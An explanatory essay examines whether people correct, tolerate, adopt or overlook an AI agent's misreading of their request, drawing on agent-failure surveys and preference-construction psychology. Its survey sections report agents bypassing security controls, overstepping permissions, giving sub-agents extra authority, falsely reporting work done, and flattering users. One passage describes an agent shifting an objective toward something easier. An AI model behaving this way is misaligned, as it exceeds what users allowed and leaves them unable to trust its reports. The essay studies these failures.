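# Whether people correct or ratify an AI agent's misreading of what they asked for

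## What can happen when an agent delivers something other than what was meant?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task of several steps on someone's behalf, such as researching and writing a report, changing a program's code, or reorganising a folder of files. The person it acts for, who receives the result, is called the principal, a term from the economics of delegation. Delegating whole tasks has become common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

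A request of one or two sentences leaves most decisions open, so the agent has to interpret it and can misread it even when trying to do what the principal wants. A misreading occurs when the agent's interpretation differs from what the principal meant when asking. How the principal then responds is partly a psychological question. Researchers in psychology have long studied whether people know what they want before they see the options, and whether they favour whatever is already in place.

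Ana has 4,000 family photographs in one folder and asks an agent to sort them "so that I can find things". She meant by person, with one album for her grandmother and one for each cousin. The agent reads the location data in the files and sorts by place. The intended result is what the request called for as the principal meant it, in this case albums by person. The delivered result is what the agent hands over, in this case albums by place.

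The intended result includes only what Ana had decided when she asked. She may never have thought about where to put a group portrait with nine relatives in it. If she hadn't, she had no intention about it for the agent to misread.

### Four responses and what they leave behind

Ana may object and have the albums changed, or change them herself. That is correction. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues gave a clear case from programming: they compared the files before and after the agent's work, discarded all of its changes and redid the fix by hand. (They rated the failure only "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate again.)

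Another possible response is tolerance. She sees that the albums are sorted by place and still prefers them sorted by person, but decides that a second round isn't worth the trouble. She would accept a re-sort if it took no effort on her part.

Ana may instead open the album from one summer in Porto, like seeing everybody together, and decide that she wants her photographs organized by place after all. This is adoption, in which a person notices the feature and comes to regard it as what they wanted. Ana may have discovered a preference she already had, or she may have formed a constructed preference. People form constructed preferences while answering or choosing, so these preferences depend on how the question or the options are presented.

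In the remaining case, unnoticed acceptance, Ana never notices the difference. The agent reports that it has sorted 4,000 photographs, and she glances at a tidy list of albums and closes the window.

"Acceptance" by itself means leaving the delivered result in place for any reason, so it covers every outcome except correction. "Ratification" is a narrower term for approving a result after the fact, knowing that it differs from the intended one. It covers tolerance and adoption but not unnoticed acceptance, because people can't approve a difference they haven't seen.

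| Response | Does Ana notice? | What does she want afterwards? | What does the record show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Yes | Albums by person | A new instruction, or photographs that she moved |
| Tolerance | Yes | Albums by person | Albums by place, unchanged |
| Adoption | Yes | Albums by place | Albums by place, unchanged |
| Unnoticed acceptance | No | Albums by person, if she thought about it | Albums by place, unchanged |

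The difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the last three cases look the same to a developer reading the logs, because nobody changed the result in any of them. A developer who treats silence as success would count all three as successes, although in two of them Ana would still rather have what she meant. A "thank you" at the end of the conversation doesn't help much, because Ana would write it if she were delighted with albums by place, but also if she hadn't looked.

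How often each response occurs matters to a common argument about AI systems that only follow instructions. Under this correctability argument, incoherent human preferences cause few problems for such systems because each task has limited stakes and people catch and correct errors. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, defends the point about catching errors for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Herd argues that developers need not specify human values in advance, since a human can correct the system along the way, both when it strays and when the human discovers that the original aim was mistaken. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd rates the approach as less easy than before but describes it as the main target that developers now pursue in practice.

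### Broken requirements and filled gaps

Ana asked her agent to sort the photographs because she wanted to be able to find things. The agent sorted them by location, which satisfied the request as she wrote it, but she can find a picture only if she remembers where it was taken.

If Ana had written "one album per person", a stranger or a second program could have spotted the fault within a minute by comparing the result with her request. Anyone can check whether a result breaks a stated requirement this way. But when the agent misreads Ana by filling a gap in her request, the result has to be checked against what she meant, and only she can do that.

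*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading agents' capabilities, describes almost the same case, in which someone tells a household robot to "organize the bookshelf" without saying whether by genre or by author. It puts detecting such a gap on one tier of ability, and talking with the user until the goal is complete on the tier above.

According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the request could reasonably be read in several ways. To Ana, family photographs are photographs of people, so it would hardly occur to her to add "by person". If the paper is right, the omitted details will often be ones the principal cares about a good deal.

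In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people omit from their questions to deep research agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversation logs from three junior researchers and selected the conversations in which the researcher rewrote the question after reading an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question included something the first lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Ana's "by person" most resembles an omitted preference.

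Three people is a very small sample. Every pair also comes from someone who saw that the answer had missed and went back, so the sample excludes researchers who didn't notice or who noticed and accepted the answer anyway. The pairs also can't show whether the researcher had the added detail in mind from the start or got it from reading the answer.

Wen and colleagues then deliberately removed details from questions in three benchmarks. They had a language model strip out the scope, the terminology, the preferences or all three (a named class of drugs became "pain relievers", for instance), and gave the complete and stripped versions to three agents. They scored every answer against the complete question. Removing scope or terminology significantly lowered the scores for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences lowered them less, and often not significantly, though a rubric score may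 not reflect how much the person would mind. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so someone who judges a report by how carefully it handles its sources could miss that it fits the original question less well.

An agent could avoid much of this by asking, but the agents in the experiment mostly didn't. They most often answered with no sign of having recognised that anything was missing, and when they did recognise a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Two of the three were compact models built for research, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and the study left out closed commercial products, which may handle gaps differently. But *AM-Bench* (2026) also reports low rates of asking across several harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5 to 10.7% of runs on most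 harnesses, and in 26.6% on an outlier called NullClaw.

If an agent doesn't ask Ana what she meant, it matters a great deal whether it mentions its guess. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates proceeding with flagged assumptions from proceeding with unflagged ones, where the agent treats unsupported information as established. One line in the agent's report, "I sorted these by place, since you didn't say", would make Ana much less likely to accept the result without noticing the guess. She could still correct the sorting, tolerate it or adopt it.

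### What users report going wrong

Ana's example is invented, and the misreading in it is mild. The broadest collection of real cases so far is the taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents*. Mittal and colleagues study what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task, even if it finishes the task.

They gathered 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 from eight Reddit communities, some about programming and others about AI agents more broadly. One author read posts from each community until finding 15 that described a failure, and the team built a first set of categories from those 120. A language model then searched growing samples for failures that the set didn't cover, and the same author reviewed each candidate, until a round found nothing new. The final set, named MANDATE, has 23 categories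 in seven groups. An automated classifier found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. Measured against labels that two of the researchers agreed on, its precision was 0.95, but it missed about a third of the failures (recall of 0.66).

The taxonomy covers more than misreading. In its largest group, with 29.0% of the instances, agents run on without progress, waste resources or stop too early. Other categories include flattery, leaks of private data and false reports about work done. The taxonomy excludes inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

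Several categories describe misreadings, or at least departures that a misreading would produce. Instruction violation (13.0% of instances) means ignoring an explicit requirement. In one scenario composed from real posts, a user names the two files that contain errors and forbids any other change, and the agent rewrites large parts of the project. Execution deviation (11.5%) means departing from the expected procedure, often a plan the user had accepted, so here too there is usually a text to check the agent's work against. Unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5%) can break a stated limit, as when an agent edits other folders after the user has told it to stay in one, but an agent that adds work the user never mentioned may only be filling a gap in the instructions.

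The case of Ana's albums most closely matches planning failure, in which an agent's plan diverges from the task or from reasonable expectations, for example by reframing the goal. One user complained that an agent kept proposing unnecessary components, such as a new email service when one already existed. Planning failure accounts for only 1.8% of the instances.

The seven-to-one ratio of broken instructions to badly filled gaps on Reddit doesn't show how often agents make each error. Mittal and colleagues warn against inferring prevalence from Reddit, and the ranking of categories there had no correlation with how many participants in their later survey had experienced each one (rank correlation 0.03). Reddit posts are probably also biased towards broken instructions, because people post about what they noticed, and a broken instruction is easier to recognise as a failure and to prove to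 strangers than a gap filled in a way the user never had in mind.

The mix of complaints also changed over the 18 months. Instruction violations, execution deviations and planning failures together fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7%. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions while users hand over larger tasks. A share of complaints isn't a failure rate, but if the researchers are right, the misreadings becoming less common are mainly those that anyone could have caught by comparing the result with the wording of the request.

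### How easy the failures are to notice

In July and August 2026 the same team surveyed 73 heavy users of agents, 45% of them in software engineering and 32% in research. Each participant judged five of the 23 categories, which gave 365 judgements, 14 to 17 per category. For each category, participants read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words and said whether they had experienced that failure. They then rated, on five-point scales, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate again. Those who had not experienced the failure rated an imagined case.

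Ratings of how noticeable a failure would be differed significantly across the 23 categories, and people tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included getting around a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, giving sub-agents more authority than the user had allowed, and reporting actions that never happened. More participants tended to have experienced the categories that were easier to notice (correlation 0.46). Of 17 raters, 15 had met an agent that gave way to the user against the evidence, and 5 had met one that got around a security control. The researchers' explanation is that social failures show in the agent's replies, while an agent may bypass a control out of the user's sight.

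The survey collected opinions about how easy failures are to notice. It didn't ask anyone to find a fault in a piece of work, and 178 of the 365 judgements came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, by about half a point on the scale. Some of that difference may come from learning, but the survey's design would also produce one by itself, because people can report experiencing a failure only if they noticed it. A user who didn't notice that their agent had filled a gap would have ticked "no".

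Some failures also go unreported because people don't recall them without a prompt. Before seeing any scenario, the 73 participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 participants who rated a description of it recognised it from their own experience.

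## Do people have a settled preference to check the result against?

A user can tell that an agent filled a gap in their request wrongly only by comparing the result with what they wanted. Ana had a preference about albums by person, but psychologists have found that people often don't form a preference until someone asks them for one.

Economists have usually assumed that people can rank any options put to them, and that any fair way of asking brings out the same ranking. The second assumption is called procedure invariance. Anyone can test it by asking the same person twice in different ways.

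### A safe bet and a long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran that test with pairs of bets. This was one pair:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, which involved no real gambling, 173 male students picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

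Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet, although anyone who would rather play the safe bet ought to want more money for it. The reverse, picking the long shot and then asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never did it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and lower it for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This hardly affects the price of a nearly certain $4, but it leaves the price of the long shot much too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number. One student said that his valuation of the long shot on its own "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

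Carelessness can't explain the pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, whether choosing or pricing, and that students make mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Those three unknowns determine how often each combination of choice and price should occur, so Lichtenstein and Slovic could solve for *p* from the combinations they observed. For the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The nearest possible case, *p* = 0.5, would make the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price equally common. But 42.5% of the answers combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and 3.1% combined a choice of the long shot with a higher price for the safe bet.

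To encourage consistency, a later experiment had 14 students play for real money and answer each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one. Six still put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. The experimenter then explained the inconsistency to those eleven. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave way only after he showed how he could take their points by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. The other two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

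Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect outside the laboratory when they repeated the study with patrons of a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reports that for one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

Slovic concluded from two decades of such results that people build their preferences on the spot when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, rather than reading them off a "master list". The preferences they build depend on the wording, the time available and the form of the answer. In his road safety example, 67% of people choosing between two programmes took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive.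 Only 4% of their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-workers think people favour the most important attribute when choosing because it gives them a reason they can easily defend.

This makes Ana's tolerance harder to interpret than it looked. If asked whether she would like the albums sorted by person or by place, she may well say "by person", since family pictures are about people. If asked how many minutes of her evening she would give to have them re-sorted, she may say almost none. Some of the gap between those answers could come from the questions themselves, as well as from the time re-sorting would take. The students' prices and choices ranked the same two bets differently even though acting on them took no effort.

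### Arbitrary at first, orderly afterwards

If people work out a value only when asked, irrelevant information can influence their answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real sale, so it was in the students' interest to answer honestly.

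| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high digits offered over three times as much for a keyboard as students with low digits, even though the digits contain no information about keyboards. Within either column, though, the offers look sensible. Over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Each fifth holds only eleven students, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the link between digits and offers was statistically significant for all six products.

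The students may not have known enough about wine, so in the later experiments Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and let people hear it first. In one experiment, 132 people stated the payment they would need to sit through the noise again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered a hypothetical offer of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. Everyone asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing after nine rounds.

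Bidding against other people didn't remove the effect of the starting number either. When groups of six to eight competed in auctions to be paid for hearing the noise, the bids within each group drew together, but around a value that depended on that group's starting number. For a minute of noise, the average bid was 67 cents in groups that started from 10 cents and $2.11 in groups that started from a dollar.

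Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine refuses it at $40 and takes it at $3 without much thought. At $25, which is within the range, almost anything can sway the decision. The person then treats that decision as a precedent and gives later answers that are consistent with it.

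A developer reading logs of consistent choices can't tell whether a user's preference came before the agent's first result or grew out of it. Suppose the agent sorts Ana's pictures into albums by place, and she keeps them that way for no particular reason. If she asks the agent next year to sort her new pictures "the same way", her requests will be as consistent as if she had always wanted albums by place.

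### Finding a preference or making one

The economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have consistent preferences, rather than making them up as they go. On this view, called the discovered preference hypothesis, people have to find out what their preferences are through practice and feedback, so their early choices are poor evidence of them.

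In 1979, Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the work on preference reversals as it applied to economics. By Slovic's account, they listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists, corrected for them, and still found the reversals. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he keeps the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much.

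The best evidence on his side comes from experiments Slovic also reports, in which reversals finally disappeared in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people can learn from penalties to answer consistently without learning what they want. In the noise auctions, which had repeated rounds and feedback but no penalties for inconsistency, the groups settled on different values.

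In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson makes a different objection. He agrees that context matters but argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. When they can't answer a question, they rely on whatever comparison is at hand. That fits the noise experiments quite well. In one of them, people also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds. The starting number had shifted the amount of money but had no detectable effect on the ranking.

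Simonson adds that people have inherent preferences that don't depend on context, including some for things they haven't yet encountered. A commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference*, calls these "dormant". On this account, experience should reveal a dormant preference. For example, a person who can't say how firm a pillow should be would know after sleeping on it for a night. The commentary also summarizes a further criticism, that researchers often chose methods likely to produce construction effects at the expense of realism.

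*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, calls the word "inherent" unclear and points out that a constructed preference can still be stable. It also argues that context can affect how much people enjoy a thing, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, a good night's sleep isn't a neutral test of the pillow. People also don't always learn from experience whether they like something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, presents three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

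These views lead to different expectations about Ana when she first opens her albums by place.

If Slovic is right, her reaction will depend on what is on the screen and what the agent asks. She might give conflicting answers to "Is this all right?" and "Would you have preferred albums by person?" According to query theory, a later account of how people construct preferences, such shifts come from the order in which people think of reasons. If she accepts the albums, Ariely and colleagues would expect her later requests to be consistent with that choice.

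Under Plott's hypothesis, her first reaction is weak evidence of what she prefers. After some months of looking for pictures, she will have learned which arrangement works for her, and she should settle on the same one whichever the agent delivered first. Simonson's argument suggests that her reaction on first opening an album is already informative, because she may recognise at once something she couldn't have put into the request.

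Plott's conditions seem to me least likely to hold for work that people hand to agents. Ana will learn whether she can find things when she looks for a picture. But someone who commissions a single report on a subject gets no second round, and no sign that a different structure would have suited them better. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a middle position, held by most researchers, in which people construct their preferences when they are new to something. People often delegate the tasks they are new to.

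### Agents with users who don't yet know

Most tests of whether agents ask good questions assume a user who could answer any of them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, replace that user with one who has to learn. Their model, CoPref, borrows a distinction from the economics of information:

- *Search features* are those a person can state when asked, such as a price limit or a size.
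- *Experience features* need examples. A person knows whether they like a neckline when they see it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation, because the person lacks the knowledge to have a view. Few shoppers can say whether they want viscose or lyocell.

A modelled user starts the conversation aware of only a few preferences. Whenever a message from the agent brings up a feature in a suitable way, the user gains a preference on it. A question is enough for a search feature, but an experience feature requires an example and a credence feature requires an explanation.

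Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Every feature except gender was a search feature for some people and an experience feature for others.

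That is decent evidence that people can't answer every question without help, but weaker evidence about where their answers came from. The researchers counted a preference as unlocked if the participant typed anything into the box, and a person who has just asked for examples of necklines will probably feel obliged to pick one. Nobody checked whether participants would give the same answer a week later.

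CoShop, the benchmark built on the model, puts agents in conversation with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is an item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the shopper then picks one, using only the preferences it has gained so far. The agent's score is how often the shopper picks the target.

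The best scores among five frontier models were 56% on clothes (by GPT-5.2), 46% on films and 20% on books. Searching was not the main obstacle, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it had the user's full preferences from the start and 28% when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% with users who could answer any question and 28% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but did not volunteer explanations, so users gained no preferences on credence features, the ones that needed explaining.

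Sometimes the agent found the right item and the user passed it over. GPT-5.2 included the target in its five clothing recommendations in 65% of runs. The user picked it nine percentage points less often. Poor descriptions in the agents' reports explain some of this gap, but for most models the larger cause was that the user had not learned enough to tell the target from similar items. A person in that position would accept the wrong item without complaint.

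"Preference construction" is an odd name for this, because every modelled user has a target item from the outset, the target fixes what they want on every feature, and a preference once gained never changes. The conversation uncovers existing preferences, which is much closer to Plott's view than to Slovic's. If a real customer came to like a different jacket while talking to the agent, CoShop would count that as a failure. The benchmark measures how well agents help people find out what they already want, if they have such a settled preference, and it can't detect when someone adopts a new preference during the conversation.

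*Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about expert work such as programming, proposes that the person and the agent build the objective alongside the solution, revising the objective as they learn more about the problem from drafts. The idea comes from multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research that assumes a decision maker's preferences don't exist in advance.

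They warn that an agent that helps write the objective can shift it towards something easier to achieve. Their remedies include a separate monitoring agent that alerts the person to changes nobody clearly announced, and a rule that the person's preferences take priority in any conflict with the agent's. The monitor seems useful, but the rule helps only when the person already has a preference that could conflict with the agent's, and those are the cases where joint construction was least needed.

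### Telling an agent or showing it

If people struggle to say what they want, an agent might do better by watching what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 adults in the United States between February and April that year. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the written instructions and another copy the 13 earlier choices, and compared how often each correctly predicted the new choices.

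The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small. It looks bigger when compared with the model's 65% accuracy without any information about the person, because the instructions added six points and the choices nine. As few as two earlier choices did as well as the instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs or from those designed to catch inconsistency.

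People seem to have left some of their preferences out of the instructions they wrote. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, a copy of Claude following them reached 73%, though Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long. People also didn't know which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they chose the more accurate one 56% of the time (excluding ties), which is not significantly better than chance.

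The result for the least consistent choosers bears most directly on unstable preferences. Ellis and Huang included questions of a type devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one question, a person chooses between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. In another, the choice is between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Both chances in the second question are a quarter of those in the first, so under standard expected utility theory a person should choose the same prize both times, but many people don't. The researchers counted up to four such departures per person.

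Both agents were less accurate for people with more departures, but accuracy fell faster for the agent with written instructions. Each extra departure lowered that agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered the accuracy of the agent with past choices by 2.6. The two agents did not differ significantly among people with no departures. The advantage of the agent with past choices was about six points larger among people with all four departures than among people with none.

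Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent people may have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words, rather than not knowing what they want. I find that plausible, because past choices would not help predict new ones if people chose on a whim. But the agents still got about a quarter of the choices wrong overall, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which errors were the agent's mistakes and which came from the person's own wavering. Lotteries are also an unusually simple case, because they differ only in money and odds, and people don't have to look at the result every day.

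### Which parts of a request are settled

Budgets and dates are the most likely to be settled beforehand, because something outside the person usually sets them. If Ana has $40 for printing and her grandmother's birthday is on the 12th, she knows both before the agent starts, and clever wording won't change either. But the $40 only limits what she can spend. Judging by the social security number evidence, how much a printed album is worth to her may be hardly settled at all.

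Strong dislikes are probably settled, like budgets. They rule out options outside the range a person would accept, and Ariely and colleagues would expect decisions about those options to be easy. This is uncertain because their evidence concerns prices, and because a dislike should be firmest when it comes from experience. Someone who has never used an album sorted by place has no such experience to base a dislike on. Simple rankings on a familiar scale, such as preferring the better wine or the shorter noise, also seem fairly settled.

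People's preferences are less settled than that about much of what an agent has to decide, including how to weigh one good thing against another, as in the road safety problem, and anything they can judge only from examples or after an explanation. For a research report, the length and the date range are often search features. The structure, the level of detail and the balance between breadth and depth are more like necklines, and the choice of a statistical method may be closer to viscose and lyocell. These categories shift with expertise, so a feature that one user can specify in a word may mean nothing to another.

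Ana's preference for albums by person falls somewhere in between. She could have stated it if the agent had asked, which makes it a search feature in CoPref's terms and gives her something definite to check the result against. But she settled on it without having seen the alternative, and by the time she can compare the two, one is already in her folder.

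## Does a result gain an advantage from already being in place?

The agent has already sorted Ana's albums by place when she first compares that arrangement with the one she meant. Status quo bias is the tendency to keep whatever is in place more often than its merits justify. If the bias extends to agents' work, Ana could keep an arrangement that she would never have chosen if she had been offered both.

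### An inheritance and four investments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and picks one of four investments. In the status quo version, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant part already in one of the four and decides whether to leave it there. This version describes the taxes and commissions on a change as insignificant. No student answered both versions, so the bias can be seen only by comparing groups.

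These are four of the options, each from a question that offered four:

| Option | Share choosing it when nothing was in place | When it was in place | When another option was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 70% of a safety budget on cars, 30% on roads | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| Municipal bonds | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Job at a prestigious East Coast college | 52% | 65% | 29% |
| Red car | 22% | 53% | 15% |

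In 46 of the questionnaire's 66 cases, an option was most popular when it was already in place, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when another option was in place. However, some groups had fewer than 20 students, and only 31 of 54 tests were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up the results in two equations:

- share when in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share
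- share when another option is in place = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that half the students would choose with nothing in place is chosen by about 59% when it is already in place. The share rises from 10% to about 25% for an unpopular option, but only from 90% to about 92% for a popular one, so being in place helps unpopular options most. The same equations would hold if 17% of people kept whatever they had and everyone else chose as though nothing were in place, but something close to them could also arise if everyone felt a mild pull toward what they had. We therefore can't infer from them how strongly any one person, such as Ana, would be drawn to what she has.

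Asking her wouldn't help much either. When the researchers explained the bias afterwards, most students accepted that the group had shown it but seemed unaware of it in themselves.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues estimated that the original study had too few participants for its purpose. They registered their predictions, then repeated some of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans. The bias appeared again in the questions about the safety budget, the investments and the college jobs, and was strongest for the budget. They found little or no bias in the question about the car's colour, and no colour showed it consistently in both samples.

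The effect can also appear in conversation with a chatbot. For *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot ask 1,100 people three of the questions. For the college question, the chatbot told some people that they already worked at one of two colleges and presented the same two jobs to others as new offers. The researchers report robust biases.

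### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at decisions with money at stake, since nothing depends on an answer to a questionnaire. In 1986, Harvard employees could choose among eight health plans. The long-established Blue Cross plan had covered 62% of employees in 1980 but had since lost share to newer plans. Employees enrolled since before 1980 were more likely to have it than recent enrollees of the same age. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33.0% of the longtime enrollees had the plan, against 12.4% of the recent ones. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50.0% and 24.7%. If the longtime enrollees had kept the plan only because it suited them, recent enrollees of the same age should have chosen it about as often.

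An earlier study found that only about 3% of employees switched plans in a year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that employees would have had to switch at more than ten times the actual rate to bring the older staff's choices close to the newcomers'.

Some of those loyal members probably stayed for a good reason, since leaving the plan could mean leaving a doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of physician, 466 members moved to it in the first year, about 5% of all enrollees. People who will move to a cheaper version of their plan but not to a competitor are noticing differences between plans, and not wanting to change doctors explains their choice at least as well as a bias does.

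The pension data come from a scheme in which American academics divided their contributions between a fund of bonds and property and a fund of shares. They could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, and only one in three felt that their original split had been an informed choice. But new participants chose splits similar to those of existing participants of the same age, with somewhat larger gaps among older people. The data are good evidence that people rarely reopen a decision, but they only weakly suggest that people would decide differently if they did.

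### How much defaults change, and how unevenly

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out arrangement, where a person must act to avoid the option, with an opt-in one, where a person must act to get it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where people made a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

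The default had a significant positive effect in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling chance. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental decisions. The 27-point average is therefore not a reliable forecast for a new setting, and a folder of photographs differs greatly from most of the settings studied.

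Comparing opt-in with opt-out also doesn't show which default produces the effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an organ donation study in which 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Almost the whole gap therefore came from the default against donating, while the default in favour added three points. Already being in place may help one option a great deal and its rival hardly at all. The paper adds that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent than the early results suggested.

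### Why people leave things as they are

Switching costs can make it sensible to keep what one has, because changing takes effort, deciding whether to change takes thought, and the replacement may turn out worse. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that such costs couldn't explain their questionnaire results, because the wording or the situation excluded them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that people imagined costs anyway, such as moving house for a new college job. The bias mostly disappeared when the question was about changing the colour of a car on order, which takes one word to the dealer and leaves the buyer knowing exactly what will arrive. That supports the switching-cost explanation. But the bias was strongest in the safety budget question, where moving money between two programmes would have no switching costs for the person answering.

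**Loss aversion** is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If Ana judges a change against what she has now, she would lose the album from Porto and gain one for her grandmother, and the loss would count for more. Researchers also use loss aversion to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought loss aversion explained only part of the bias, because they also found the bias in questions worded without gains or losses. They named three: the safety budget, the car colour, and an exercise in which students leased aircraft for an airline two years running. The car colour result has since failed to replicate well, and the leasing exercise gave a significant effect in only two of its four versions, so their argument now depends mostly on the budget question.

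**Reading the default as advice.** In the budget question, unlike the car question, a safety commission presumably had some reason for its current split, so people may treat that split as advice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser raised this possibility. It could also explain part of the default effect, if people take the pre-selected option as a recommendation from whoever selected it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the person setting them. Neither switching costs nor loss aversion would predict that, because neither depends on who set the default.

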